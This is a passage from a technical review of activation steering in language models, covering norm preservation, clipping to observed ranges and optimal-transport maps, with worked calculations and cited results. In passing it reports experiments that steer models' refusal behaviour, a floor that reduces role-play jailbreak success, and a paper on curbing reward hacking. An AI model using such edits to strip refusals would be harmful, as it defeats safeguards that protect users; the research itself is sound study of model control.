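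These methods assume that a state's direction carries the concept and that preserving its norm protects the model. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both assumptions on seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment.

To test the first assumption, they trained linear probes on the full hidden state, on the state rescaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, discarding the norm never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Probes trained on the norm alone scored between 45% and 58%, where chance is 50%. This held even for Gemma, whose norms vary widely. So for these concepts, the direction contains almost all the information a linear probe can use.

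For the second, they compared six edits. All used the same concept direction, a difference of class means from 256 pairs of examples, and acted on a single layer three-quarters of the way through the model.

| Edit | Setting shared by all tokens | Norm after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | Strength α | Changes |
| Fixed addition, then rescaling | Strength α | Original |
| Matched addition | Score γ | Changes |
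| Strict rotation (Spherical Steering) | Score γ | Original |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Angle turned | Original |
| Rotation with a norm factor | Score γ and factor β | β times the original |

Edits with a shared strength or angle leave tokens with different scores, so Aparin and Gaintseva adjusted that strength or angle until the average score matched the target. They then measured success on each dataset's task, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, and accuracy on 300 exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark.

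Rescaling had little effect on task results or perplexity for fixed addition at most strengths. Length mattered more for edits that set each token's score. Strict rotation and matched addition gave similar results at low target scores, but rotation had much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy at high target scores.

Both comparisons change only the state's length, not its direction, so their disagreement is odd. One possible reason is that fixed addition barely turns a very long state. In the earlier example, adding 8.75 to a state of length 10 raised its score from 0.1 to 0.7. The same addition to a state of length 1000 would raise the score only from 0.1 to 0.109. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's state is unusually long, and the token acts as an attention sink, a position to which other tokens give a lot of attention regardless of its content. Fixed addition would leave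 that state almost unchanged, while setting every token's score would turn it as far as the rest. Length may then matter only after the turning has disrupted the model. This conjecture fits another of their results. Rotation by a fixed angle, which also turns long states, had much higher perplexity at large angles than fixed addition with rescaling, although both preserve the norm.

The last experiment kept the target score fixed and varied only β. The middle columns of the table give perplexity as a multiple of the unedited model's, averaged over models and datasets. The last two columns give the change in task performance in percentage points.

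| Target score γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, lengthening the state by 20% (β = 1.2) cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 without reducing task performance. This was the longest setting tested, and it had the lowest perplexity in every test at that score, so the best length could be greater. Perplexity followed the same order in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 453 times the baseline for β = 1 and 282 times for β = 1.2.

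However, a model whose perplexity is 84 times the baseline is hardly more usable than one at 152 times. The task gain at γ = 0.7 was also smaller than at 0.3 or 0.5. At γ = 0.3, the edits achieved most of the available gain with perplexity about 1.7 times the baseline, and the choice of norm made almost no difference. In practice, a smaller angle helps far more than a better norm.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed norm limits how much information a state can hold, so a strongly expressed concept crowds out the rest. This can't happen at the input of the next module, because normalisation makes that input the same for every β. Any crowding would have to come from the later additions, which are larger relative to a shorter state. Their results are compatible with this account but don't test it separately.

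They also tested states with the same norm and the same concept score that differed only in v, the direction of the rest of the state. Tilting v by 0.1 radians (about 6°) raised perplexity by 5% to 6%, and 0.2 radians raised it by 22% to 23%. The damage was greatest when the tilt followed directions in which natural states vary most. An edit therefore has to preserve the other information in the state as well as give it the correct norm and the intended amount of the concept.

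### Is norm preservation essential?

Two other papers from 2026 report large benefits from methods that include norm preservation. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic text with three safeguards. They rescaled the edited state to its original norm, limited its position along the concept direction, and penalised repeated words when choosing the next token. Using all three cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two-thirds. Since they only switched the safeguards on and off together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from preserving the norm. The repetition penalty doesn't change the hidden state, and the limit on position can change the norm again if it is applied after the rescaling, as they describe.

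Dang and Ngo go further and argue that Angular Steering's formula fails to preserve the norm, that this pushes states off-distribution, and that effective steering requires preserving the norm. Their replacement rotates the in-plane part of the state by θ, whatever its starting angle. They compared the two formulas on three models, using the same layers and θ, and measured how often steering changed the models' refusal behaviour. According to one automatic classifier, steering succeeded on 68% to 85% of test prompts with their formula and on at most 3% with Angular Steering's.

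But the formula they give for Angular Steering does preserve the norm. Its two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem

‖z′‖² = ‖z − p‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖z‖²

for every state and every θ. Dang and Ngo's proof considers θ = 0, where one would expect no edit, and shows that the formula usually changes the state anyway. They conclude that the norm changes as well, which does not follow. If the in-plane part is (3, 4), setting θ to 0 moves it to (5, 0), and both have length 5.

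The two formulas define θ differently. In Angular Steering it is the vector's final angle, while in Dang and Ngo's version it is the angle by which the vector turns. The vector (3, 4) starts at 53°, so with θ = 200° Angular Steering moves it to 200° and Dang and Ngo's formula moves it to 253°. Repeating the edit increases the difference, because Dang and Ngo's formula turns the vector by another 200° while Angular Steering leaves it at 200°. Dang and Ngo chose the θ that worked best for their own formula and used it for both, so their comparison tests two different final angles at the same norm.

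The failures also don't look like the collapse they attribute to unnatural norms. With Angular Steering's formula, 97% to 98% of replies still contained standard refusal phrases, as if the edit had missed its target. Their main experiment applied Angular Steering at every layer and at its own best angle. These phrases then disappeared on the same three models, although the text was often degraded.

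Aparin and Gaintseva's comparison is better suited to the question because it changes the length and keeps the direction fixed. Dang and Ngo do have good evidence that the choice of layers matters. They steered only layers where the average states with and without the concept lie on opposite sides of zero along the concept direction. When they applied their own norm-preserving rotation at every layer, the success rate fell from 68–85% to 28–55%. One of their other classifiers still gave these replies high scores. After reading the outputs, they attributed this to the classifier's tendency to flag incoherent and repetitive text.

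## Does clipping to observed activation ranges keep an edit natural?

Clipping keeps an edit natural in at most one respect. It keeps a chosen number, usually the state's position along the concept direction, within the range that ordinary inputs produce. Norm preservation doesn't limit that position, so the rotated state in the earlier example could keep its length and still end up 45 standard deviations from the mean. Clipping prevents this, but it doesn't control the rest of the state, and its effect depends heavily on which activations set the range.

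### Three operations called clipping

Let p = s·z be the position of a state along the concept direction, and let [a, b] be a range observed in natural activations.

A percentile intervention discards the current position and replaces it with a fixed percentile of the training distribution, for example the 95th if the concept should be present and the 5th if it should be absent. With Q(u) for the value that a fraction u of the training positions fall below, this is

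p′ = Q(0.95) or p′ = Q(0.05)

Interval clamping applies to the position p̃ that some other edit has produced. If p̃ is outside the range, clamping moves it to the nearer end:

p′ = min(max(p̃, a), b)

A source-range gate applies to the position before the edit. With T for the edit,

p′ = T(p) if a ≤ p ≤ b, and p′ = p otherwise

The table gives an illustrative calculation in which natural positions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the observed range is −2 to 2, and the edit adds 3.

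| Starting position | Addition alone | Percentile intervention | Addition, then clamping | Gate, then addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.64 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.64 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.64 | 2 | 2.5 |

The gate allows a result of 3.5, well outside the range, because the starting position, 0.5, was inside the range. Clamping keeps every result inside the range. If the edit is strong enough to push every state past b, clamping gives them all the same position, as a percentile intervention does. Making the edit stronger then has no effect.

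### Percentile interventions in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of human-chosen concepts and bases its answer on those concepts alone, so a user can correct a concept and get a new answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that predicts 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and uses them to choose among 200 species. In two of their three training schemes, the species classifier receives logits, the raw scores that a sigmoid function converts into probabilities. A user who confirms that the wing is red supplies a probability of 1, whose logit is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to its 95th percentile over the training data when the attribute was present, and to its 5th percentile when it was absent.

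These corrections made the species predictions more accurate, but they helped more under the third scheme. That scheme trains the species classifier on the true 0-or-1 attribute values, so a corrected value is the kind of input the classifier was trained on. Koh and colleagues suspected that their percentile rule, which they call ad hoc, was partly responsible for the difference. They trained another version whose species classifier receives probabilities, so a user can enter 0 or 1 directly. Corrections worked better in this version, but its error rate without corrections was higher (22.4% compared with 19.9%).

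The corrections were not fully effective even though every corrected logit was within its observed range. The combination of values may be part of the reason. When a user corrects most of the attributes, most of the logits are at one of two extreme values at once, whereas in an ordinary photograph some attributes are clear and others doubtful.

### Limits that depend on the input

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, calculate separate limits for each image. Their method explains a classifier's mistake by finding concepts whose addition or removal would correct it. For example, if the classifier mistakes a zebra for a wild dog, adding "stripes" to the hidden state might produce the right answer.

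For each concept, they train a linear classifier on images with and without it, usually 100 of each. It gives every hidden state a margin, the signed distance from the boundary:

d = s·z + φ

Here s is the concept direction and φ is a constant. If d_max is the largest margin in the training images, the method adds w·d_max·s to the state, so a weight of w = 1 adds as much of the concept as the most extreme example contains. The new margin is d + w·d_max. Requiring it to be no larger than d_max gives

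w ≤ (d_max − d)/d_max

If the margin is already positive, the image counts as having the concept and the upper limit on w is zero. With d_max = 4, an image at d = 1 therefore can't receive any more of the concept. An image at d = −1 has an upper limit of 1.25, and a weight at that limit adds 5 to the margin, raising it to 4. For removal, the same reasoning gives a lower limit, w ≥ (d_min − d)/d_max, where d_min is the most negative margin. The published formula divides by d_min instead, which gives this limit the wrong sign. An optimiser then searches for a few weights that correct the answer and clamps them to their limits after every step.

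The evidence for the limits consists of individual examples. In one, Abid and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of dogs with either water or a bed. For a misclassified photo that already contained water, a simpler method without limits still suggested adding water, while the method with limits ranked water lower. The lower ranking makes the explanation more sensible, but the example doesn't test whether the edited hidden state is natural.

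### Standard deviations as a unit of strength

Scaling an edit by the standard deviation of natural activations does not limit the result to their observed range. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) steers language models towards truthful answers by editing the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module. For each head, the method measures the standard deviation σ of natural outputs along a truthful direction θ, then adds ασθ at every generated token, where α sets the strength of the edit.

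This scaling makes α comparable between heads whose outputs differ in size. It doesn't limit the edited output, so one that starts 2 standard deviations above the mean ends up 2 + α standard deviations above it. Li and colleagues chose α by experiment and advise users to tune it by trial and error. Even with no limit on the range, the edits raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a 2023 model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

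Their probe results allow a rough estimate of the size of a natural shift. In the best head of LLaMA-7B (2023), a linear probe separated true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. If the two classes were equally common and Gaussian with the same spread, their averages would be about 1.4 standard deviations apart. An α of 1.4 would then move the average false answer to the average true one.

Strengths used in practice can be much larger. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) used the same method to reduce toxicity in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Among strengths that raised perplexity by less than one point, the best was 3 for Llama and 8 for Gemma. If those strengths are in standard deviations, as in the original method, a strength of 8 moves an average output far outside its usual range with little loss of fluency.

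### Clamping the position along the concept direction

Eshraghi and colleagues add a steering vector first and clamp afterwards. If z̃ is the steered state and p̃ its position along s, they compute the clamped position and add the difference back to the state:

z′ = z̃ + (min(max(p̃, a), b) − p̃)s

This residual correction changes only the position along s. The paper describes the lower limit as a way to suppress what remains of the concept, but a lower limit can only raise a value.

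They clamp to a range of 0 to 40 in both models, but their chosen steering strengths were 2 to 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 to 35 for Gemma 2 2B. When the edit adds the concept, a Llama state can reach the upper limit only if it was already at 37.5 or higher, while a Gemma state can reach it from as low as 5. The clamp could therefore matter often in Gemma but almost never in Llama. Their ablation, described earlier, doesn't separate the clamp's effect from those of the other two safeguards.

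There is better evidence from an experiment in which clamping was the whole edit. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, worked with a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other characters it can play. They set a floor τ on the position along this direction:

p′ = max(p, τ)

States above the floor stay as they are. To choose τ, Lu and colleagues compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of 912,000 responses from both the default assistant and other characters. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. Applying this floor in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B or 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four benchmarks. They chose the layers and percentile using the same kinds of test, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

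The experiment shows that an edit can stay within a moderate range and still change behaviour. It provides less evidence about whether the edited states are natural, because harmful-response rates and benchmark scores don't measure where those states lie. The chosen floor was also close to the assistant's average position. If the assistant's positions are spread evenly around that average, about half of its ordinary states are below the floor and the edit moves them too.

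### The source-range gate

Rodríguez and colleagues introduce Activation Transport, which learns a separate map for each number in the hidden state, for example from its values in toxic sentences to its values in non-toxic ones. They learn each map from a few hundred sentences, which contain few extreme values, so the map is least reliable for those values. They therefore apply it only to values between the smallest and largest source values in the sample (here, the toxic ones) and leave values outside this range unedited.

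They use the gate to remove a concept but not to induce one. In removal, the source values are typically less spread out than the target values, so the map stretches them. Without a gate, the map would push a value that is already far outside the source range even further out.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the gate on toxicity reduction in Gemma 2 2B. They compared eight ranges, from the 40th–60th percentiles of the source sample to the full observed range, and also tried no limit. For their main method, the full observed range reduced toxicity the most among settings that raised perplexity by less than one point. Removing the limit raised perplexity further.

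The narrow ranges are hard to interpret because they also reduce the amount of editing. A gate at the 40th and 60th percentiles leaves about 80% of source values unedited, so its effect should be weaker whether or not the remaining edits are more natural. Comparing the full range with no limit should mostly avoid this problem, because a new value falls outside the range of 500 earlier ones only about 0.4% of the time if all come from the same distribution.

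However, Rodríguez and colleagues compute A from values averaged over the tokens of each sentence, while the map acts on individual tokens, which vary more. Suppose each sentence has 20 tokens with independent values of standard deviation 1. The averages then have a standard deviation of 0.22, and 500 of them typically range from about −0.68 to 0.68. About half of individual token values lie outside that range and would go unedited. Tokens in a real sentence are not independent, so the true share is probably smaller, but the gate may still lower perplexity partly by editing less.

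Even with a perfectly chosen range, a gate restricts only the map's inputs. If the source range is −2 to 2 and the map is T(p) = 2p + 1, accepted values can end up anywhere from −3 to 5, and the gate doesn't check whether 5 is natural for the target. The gate also separates similar states, since a value of 1.9 moves to 4.8 while a value of 2.1 stays unchanged. In toxicity reduction, the gate can leave the most extreme toxic values unchanged.

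### Which activations should set the range?

The largest observed value depends on the number of examples. For a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100, and 3.9 for 10,000. Abid and colleagues usually had 100 positive images per concept but only 10 for "skin hair", so that concept's upper limit would tend to be about one standard deviation lower solely because of the smaller sample.

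Percentiles are more stable than the observed minimum and maximum. The 95th percentile of a standard normal distribution is 1.64 regardless of sample size, but 5% of natural values exceed it. Clipping each of 4096 coordinates to its 5th–95th percentile range would therefore change about 410 coordinates of a typical natural state, making it less natural.

A range from pooled data can also be wrong for the target concept. On the scale introduced earlier, states without the concept average −1 and states with it average +1. Suppose each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. If half the pooled examples have the concept, their 95th percentile is 1.64. If only 2% do, the percentile is −0.07, so an intervention meant to make the concept present would leave the state about halfway between the groups. Computing the range only from examples with the concept avoids this but requires labels.

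Another option is to choose a value between the two groups. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does this with the angular score, comparing cases where a model describes a concept in coherent English with cases where it acts the concept out. It sets the floor midway between the tails of the two distributions.

The range also depends on the kind of text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that Assistant Axis floors calibrated on English for Qwen 3 32B don't transfer to other languages. If the model's activations in a language are normally below the English floor, clamping changes them even when there is nothing to correct.

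### When clipping makes an edit too weak

Clipping makes an edit too weak when the later layers respond only to values beyond the limit. In Che and Li's experiment on unfamiliar names, described earlier, a value beyond the feature's observed range clearly changed how often the model declined to answer, but a value near the feature's 95th percentile changed it little or not at all.

Clipping the upper tail may also remove the values that best distinguish a concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) compares activations in Llama 3.2 11B Vision for inputs with and without a concept. The two distributions overlap, and they separate most clearly at the highest activations of inputs that have the concept. Clipping at a typical value for the concept could therefore leave the edited state in a range that is also common for inputs without it.

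A poorly chosen direction causes a similar problem. Galeone and colleagues found that the directions for detecting and controlling hallucination are far apart. In such cases, an edit along the detecting direction must be long to move the hidden state much along the controlling one, and clipping prevents long edits. Using a better direction would help more than widening the clipping range.

Editing one layer may also not be enough. Lu and colleagues had to apply their floor at several layers at once to get a useful effect. A stricter threshold can strengthen the edit too, but it changes more states. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes this trade-off for upper limits that remove unwanted content from a model's reasoning and floors that add missing content.

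### Values that are natural only one at a time

Limiting each coordinate separately doesn't restrict how their values combine. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the edited state was within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean on each coordinate, but that combination of values almost never occurred naturally.

Limits on several concepts can even fail to keep each concept within its own range. Suppose two of Abid and colleagues' concept directions have a cosine of 0.6, as related concepts such as "bed" and "pillow" might. Both concepts have a maximum margin of 4 in the training images, and an image starts at −1 on each, so the formula allows adding up to 5 units of either concept. Adding 5 units of both raises each margin by 5 from its own concept and by 0.6 × 5 = 3 from the other, to 7. Both weights are within their limits, but both margins are far above the training maximum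 of 4.

Clipping can also make a set of edited states unnatural even if each one looks ordinary. Natural states with a concept are spread over a range of positions, while a percentile intervention gives every edited state the same position. Interval clamping also piles states up at the limit when many edits overshoot. A classifier could easily tell such a set from a natural one because many of its states share the same position. Narrowing or widening the range moves the pile-up but doesn't restore the natural spread.

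## How does transport match the target concept's distribution?

Transport moves each source state to the corresponding place in the target concept's distribution. A state near the source average goes near the target average, and an unusual state stays about as unusual. Transport fits the edit to the spread of the target examples, whereas clipping can pile many states up at one value. In practice, researchers use simplified maps that match only some properties of the target, usually the mean and spread of each coordinate. Experiments on language models have produced conflicting results on how much matching the spread improves on shifting the mean alone.

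### Many maps reach the same target

Let the source distribution be the distribution of hidden states from inputs without a concept, and the target distribution be that of hidden states from inputs with it. A transport map is a function T such that if z follows the source distribution, T(z) follows the target distribution. The edited states as a group therefore have the same distribution as natural states with the concept, though an individual edited state may not fit its own context.

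Among all maps that turn the source distribution into the target distribution, optimal transport selects the one with the smallest average squared distance between z and T(z). Suppose each state is a single number a, the source is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target is a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. Both 4 + 0.5a and 4 − 0.5a turn the source into the target. The average squared distance is 16.25 for the first map and 18.25 for the second, which needlessly reverses the order of the states. Moving states as little as possible should help to preserve their other content, but the criterion doesn't measure that content.

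### Keeping the percentile in one dimension

In one dimension, the optimal map never reverses the order of two states. If a₁ is smaller than a₂ but goes to the larger of two destinations, b₁ > b₂, swapping the destinations reduces the total squared distance by 2(a₂ − a₁)(b₁ − b₂). A map that keeps the order also keeps each state's percentile. Write F_s(a) for the share of source values below a, the source's cumulative distribution, and Q_t(u) for the value that a fraction u of target values fall below, the target's quantile function. The map is

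T(a) = Q_t(F_s(a))

A state at the 30th percentile of the source therefore goes to the 30th percentile of the target.

For two Gaussians with means m_s and m_t and standard deviations σ_s and σ_t, F_s(a) = Φ((a − m_s)/σ_s) and Q_t(u) = m_t + σ_t Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of N(0, 1). Substituting one into the other cancels Φ and leaves an affine map, a slope times a plus a constant:

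T(a) = m_t + (σ_t/σ_s)(a − m_s)

If the standard deviations are equal, the slope is 1 and the map is a mean shift, T(a) = a + m_t − m_s. The table compares the two maps in an illustrative calculation using the distributions above.

| Starting state | After a mean shift | Target standard deviations from target mean | After the affine map | Target standard deviations from target mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
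| −2 | 2 | −4 | 3 | −2 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +4 | 5 | +2 |

The mean shift moves some states too far and others not far enough, leaving 32% of edited states more than two target standard deviations from the target mean, compared with about 5% of natural target states.

When the target is wider than the source, a mean shift leaves the edited states too narrowly spread as a group. For example, shifting N(4, 0.5²) to match the mean of N(0, 1) produces N(0, 0.5²). Each edited state still looks typical of the target, so a mean shift creates extreme states only when the target is narrower than the source.

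The match also depends on the input coming from the source. A state at 4 is already typical of the target in the first example, but the affine map moves it to 6 and the mean shift moves it to 8. Steering methods that edit every token will often edit such states.

### Matching means and covariances

With many coordinates, a Gaussian has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The optimal map between two Gaussians is again affine:

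T(z) = μ_t + A(z − μ_s), where A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

Here Σ^(1/2) is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself, and Σ^(−1/2) is its inverse. In one dimension, A reduces to σ_t/σ_s. The edited states have covariance AΣ_sA, which equals the target covariance Σ_t because the outer factors cancel when the product is expanded.

Matrices other than A also produce the right covariance. For example, if both covariances are the identity matrix, any rotation about the mean reproduces the target covariance but moves states unnecessarily. In that case, A is the identity. More generally, A only stretches or shrinks states along perpendicular directions.

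The full-covariance map also preserves Mahalanobis distance. Because Σ_t = AΣ_sA, the edited state's distance from the target mean under the target covariance equals the original state's distance from the source mean under the source covariance. By this measure, the edit can't make an ordinary source state extreme for the target.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formulas without assuming that the states are Gaussian. It finds the affine edit that changes the states least, in average squared distance, under two different requirements. If the edit only has to match the class means, the best edit is a mean shift. This is because the average squared length of the changes equals the squared length of their average plus their variance. Matching the means fixes the average change, and giving every state the same change reduces the variance to zero.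 If the edit also has to match the covariances, the best edit is the full-covariance map.

The mean shift is itself a transport map, and it is the optimal one between two Gaussians with equal covariances (*One Vector or Many?*, 2026). When the covariances differ, it still matches the target's mean, but the edited states otherwise keep the shape of the source distribution, including its covariance.

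### Matching each coordinate separately

For a hidden state with 4096 numbers, the matrix A in the full-covariance map has about 16.8 million entries, which researchers often have to estimate from only a few hundred examples. Applying the one-dimensional affine map to each coordinate separately requires 8192 numbers, a slope and a constant for each coordinate.

Coordinate-wise maps with positive slopes leave the correlations between coordinates unchanged. The edited set therefore has the target's means and spreads but the source's correlations, which is a problem if the concept changes how the coordinates vary together.

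Suppose that two source coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the target, each has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The coordinate-wise map adds 4 to both, which matches each coordinate's target mean and standard deviation. The table gives an illustrative calculation of where one state goes.

| Map | Edited state, from (1.5, −1.5) | Mahalanobis distance from target mean |
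|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise | (5.5, 2.5) | 6.7 |
| Full covariance | (4.47, 3.53) | 2.1 |

About 35% of states edited by the coordinate-wise map are further from the target mean than 99% of natural target states. Later layers can be sensitive to this because their neurons combine coordinates. For example, a neuron could compute the difference between the two coordinates, which has a standard deviation of 0.45 across natural target states and 1.41 across edited states.

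### How Activation Transport fits its maps

Activation Transport, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, uses a separate affine map for each coordinate. It first runs equal numbers of source and target sentences through the model, then averages each coordinate's values over the tokens in each sentence.

It then sorts the source averages and the target averages for one coordinate from smallest to largest and pairs them by rank. This pairing is the quantile map for two equal-sized samples, because the k-th smallest source value goes to the k-th smallest target value. The method doesn't store the pairs. It fits a straight line through them by least squares, minimising the sum of (b₍ᵢ₎ − ωa₍ᵢ₎ − β)², where a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values. The solution is

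ω = Σ(a₍ᵢ₎ − m_s)(b₍ᵢ₎ − m_t) / Σ(a₍ᵢ₎ − m_s)², β = m_t − ωm_s

The slope's denominator contains the source values. The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues mistakenly has the target values there, but the published version corrects this. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) also gives the slope as the covariance of the sorted pairs divided by the source variance. For example, with source values −1, 0 and 1 and target values 3.5, 4 and 4.5, the correct slope is 1/2 = 0.5. The misprinted formula gives 1/0.5 = 2, which would send a state at 2 to 8 instead of 5.

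The least-squares slope also equals r(σ_t/σ_s), where r is the correlation between the sorted samples. If the two distributions have the same shape, r is 1 and the line is the same as the Gaussian map. If the shapes differ, r is below 1 and the edited set is narrower than the target. For a normal source and an exponential target, r is about 0.90, so the edited values have about 90% of the target's standard deviation. Rodríguez and colleagues found that activations mostly have a single peak and that their standard deviations differ between behaviours. They considered a straight line adequate for such cases.

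The method fits the layers in order. It fits the first layer's maps, runs the sentences again with those maps in place, and fits the second layer to the new values. Otherwise, later maps would correct a difference that an earlier edit had already removed. If the classes differed by 4 at two successive layers and the first edit carried through in full, a second map fitted to unedited states would add another 4. On Gemma 2 2B, fitting in order lowered toxicity from 0.65% to 0.56%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

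The strength λ interpolates between the original value and the transported one:

T_λ(a) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At λ = 0 the state doesn't change, and at λ = 1 the transport is complete. In the example, λ = 0.5 turns the source into N(2, 0.75²). Increasing λ moves the source distribution smoothly to the target, but the distributions along the way may not be natural for either class. An edited state at 2 is two standard deviations above the source mean and four below the target mean. When removing a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues also apply the source-range gate described earlier.

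### Removing toxicity and increasing truthfulness

Rodríguez and colleagues compared the affine map with a mean shift that used the same token averages, layer-by-layer fitting and gate. To test toxicity, they had two models from 2024 continue 1000 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. A classifier and a language model judge then rated the continuations. All edits in the table used λ = 1.

| Model | Measure | Unedited | Mean shift | Affine map |
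|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Toxic, by classifier | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| | Toxic, by judge | 13.4% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| | Perplexity on Wikipedia | 13.98 | 14.21 | 14.79 |
| | Accuracy on MMLU | 53.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Toxic, by classifier | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| | Toxic, by judge | 15.0% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| | Perplexity on Wikipedia | 9.06 | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| | Accuracy on MMLU | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.5% |

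The affine map has no clear advantage on any of these measures. The classifier's results differ by much less than the variation over five runs, which was ±0.44 and ±0.21 percentage points on Gemma. Both maps did better than Inference-Time Intervention, which reached 0.74% on Gemma and 1.60% on Llama at its best strengths. Because this includes the mean shift, the improvement doesn't depend on matching the spread.

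The mean shift and the affine map may have nearly tied partly because the task was to remove a concept. In that case, the source distribution is typically narrower than the target, so a mean shift should create few extreme states. The affine map also stretches the states, which may be why it raised Gemma's perplexity slightly more.

The affine map improved truthfulness slightly more than the mean shift did. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the mean shift raised Gemma's accuracy from 21.1% to 25.1%, and the affine map raised it to 26.0%. Llama's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 32.9% with the mean shift and to 33.2% with the affine map. However, the affine map also reduced MMLU scores slightly more in both models.

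### Spread of averages and spread of tokens

Another possible reason for the near tie is that, as with the gate, a fit to sentence averages may not suit individual tokens.

Suppose each token's value is the sum of a part shared by the whole sentence and a part that varies independently from token to token. The shared part has a standard deviation of 1 in source sentences and 0.5 in target sentences, and the token part has a standard deviation of 2 in both. Individual tokens then have nearly the same standard deviation in the two classes, 2.24 in source and 2.06 in target. Averaging over 20 tokens removes most of the token part, so the averages have standard deviations of 1.10 and 0.67. A map fitted to these averages has a slope of 0.61. Applied to individual tokens, it shrinks their standard deviation to 1.37, 34% below the target. A mean shift leaves it at 2.24, 9% above the target.

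Averaging still worked better overall than the alternatives that Rodríguez and colleagues tried. On Gemma, maps fitted to each sentence's average lowered toxicity to 0.70%, with MMLU accuracy at 51.9%. Maps fitted to each sentence's last token lowered toxicity further, to 0.47%, but reduced accuracy to 48.5%. Maps fitted to each sentence's largest or smallest value reduced accuracy to below 48%.

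### Full transport as a natural strength

The affine map's main advantage appeared when Rodríguez and colleagues induced concepts. They fitted a map for each of seven concepts (football, cloud, baby, church, book, flower and balloon), using 700 sentences that contained the concept and 700 that didn't. Gemma 2 2B then generated 500 sentences at each of several strengths, and a language model judged whether the concept was present.

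With the affine map, the concept appeared most often at a strength (λ) of about 1, in a median of 87% of sentences. At higher strengths, perplexity rose quickly and the concept appeared less often. With the mean shift, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 2.5. An editor could therefore use λ = 1 with the affine map, but would have to search for the best strength with the mean shift.

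Inference-Time Intervention, which adds a constant vector as a mean shift does, matched the affine map on both concept presence and perplexity at a strength of about 5. The affine map removed the need to search for that strength, but these results don't show that it can produce better text than a well-tuned mean shift.

The two strength scales also diverge after λ = 1. For a mean shift, the interpolation formula reduces to a + λ(m_t − m_s), which is ordinary steering with an adjustable length, and the edited set keeps the source's spread at every λ. For the affine map, the slope is 1 − λ + λω, so the spread changes with λ. In the example with ω = 0.5, a strength of 2 sends every state to 8, and a higher strength reverses their order. With ω = 2, a strength of 2 triples the spread. The affine map's faster decline beyond full transport may come partly from this change in spread, not only from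 moving the average too far.

The mean shift worked best at a strength of 2.5, which moved the average state well past the target's average. If staying close to the target distribution were all that mattered, a strength near 1 should have worked best for the mean shift too. Both maps did work best at λ = 1 when Rodríguez and colleagues induced visual styles in two image diffusion models. In one model, the affine map raised the share of images with the requested style from about 12% to about 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

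Later results suggest that full transport is a less dependable setting than the first experiment implied. Dixon and colleagues repeated the induction of the seven concepts in 2026 with the affine map at λ = 1:

| Model | Sentences with the concept | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unedited | 2% | 32.3 | 54.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, affine map | 71% | 91.2 | 46.6% |
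| Llama 3.2 3B, unedited | 4% | 24.2 | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, affine map | 25% | 38.6 | 43.1% |

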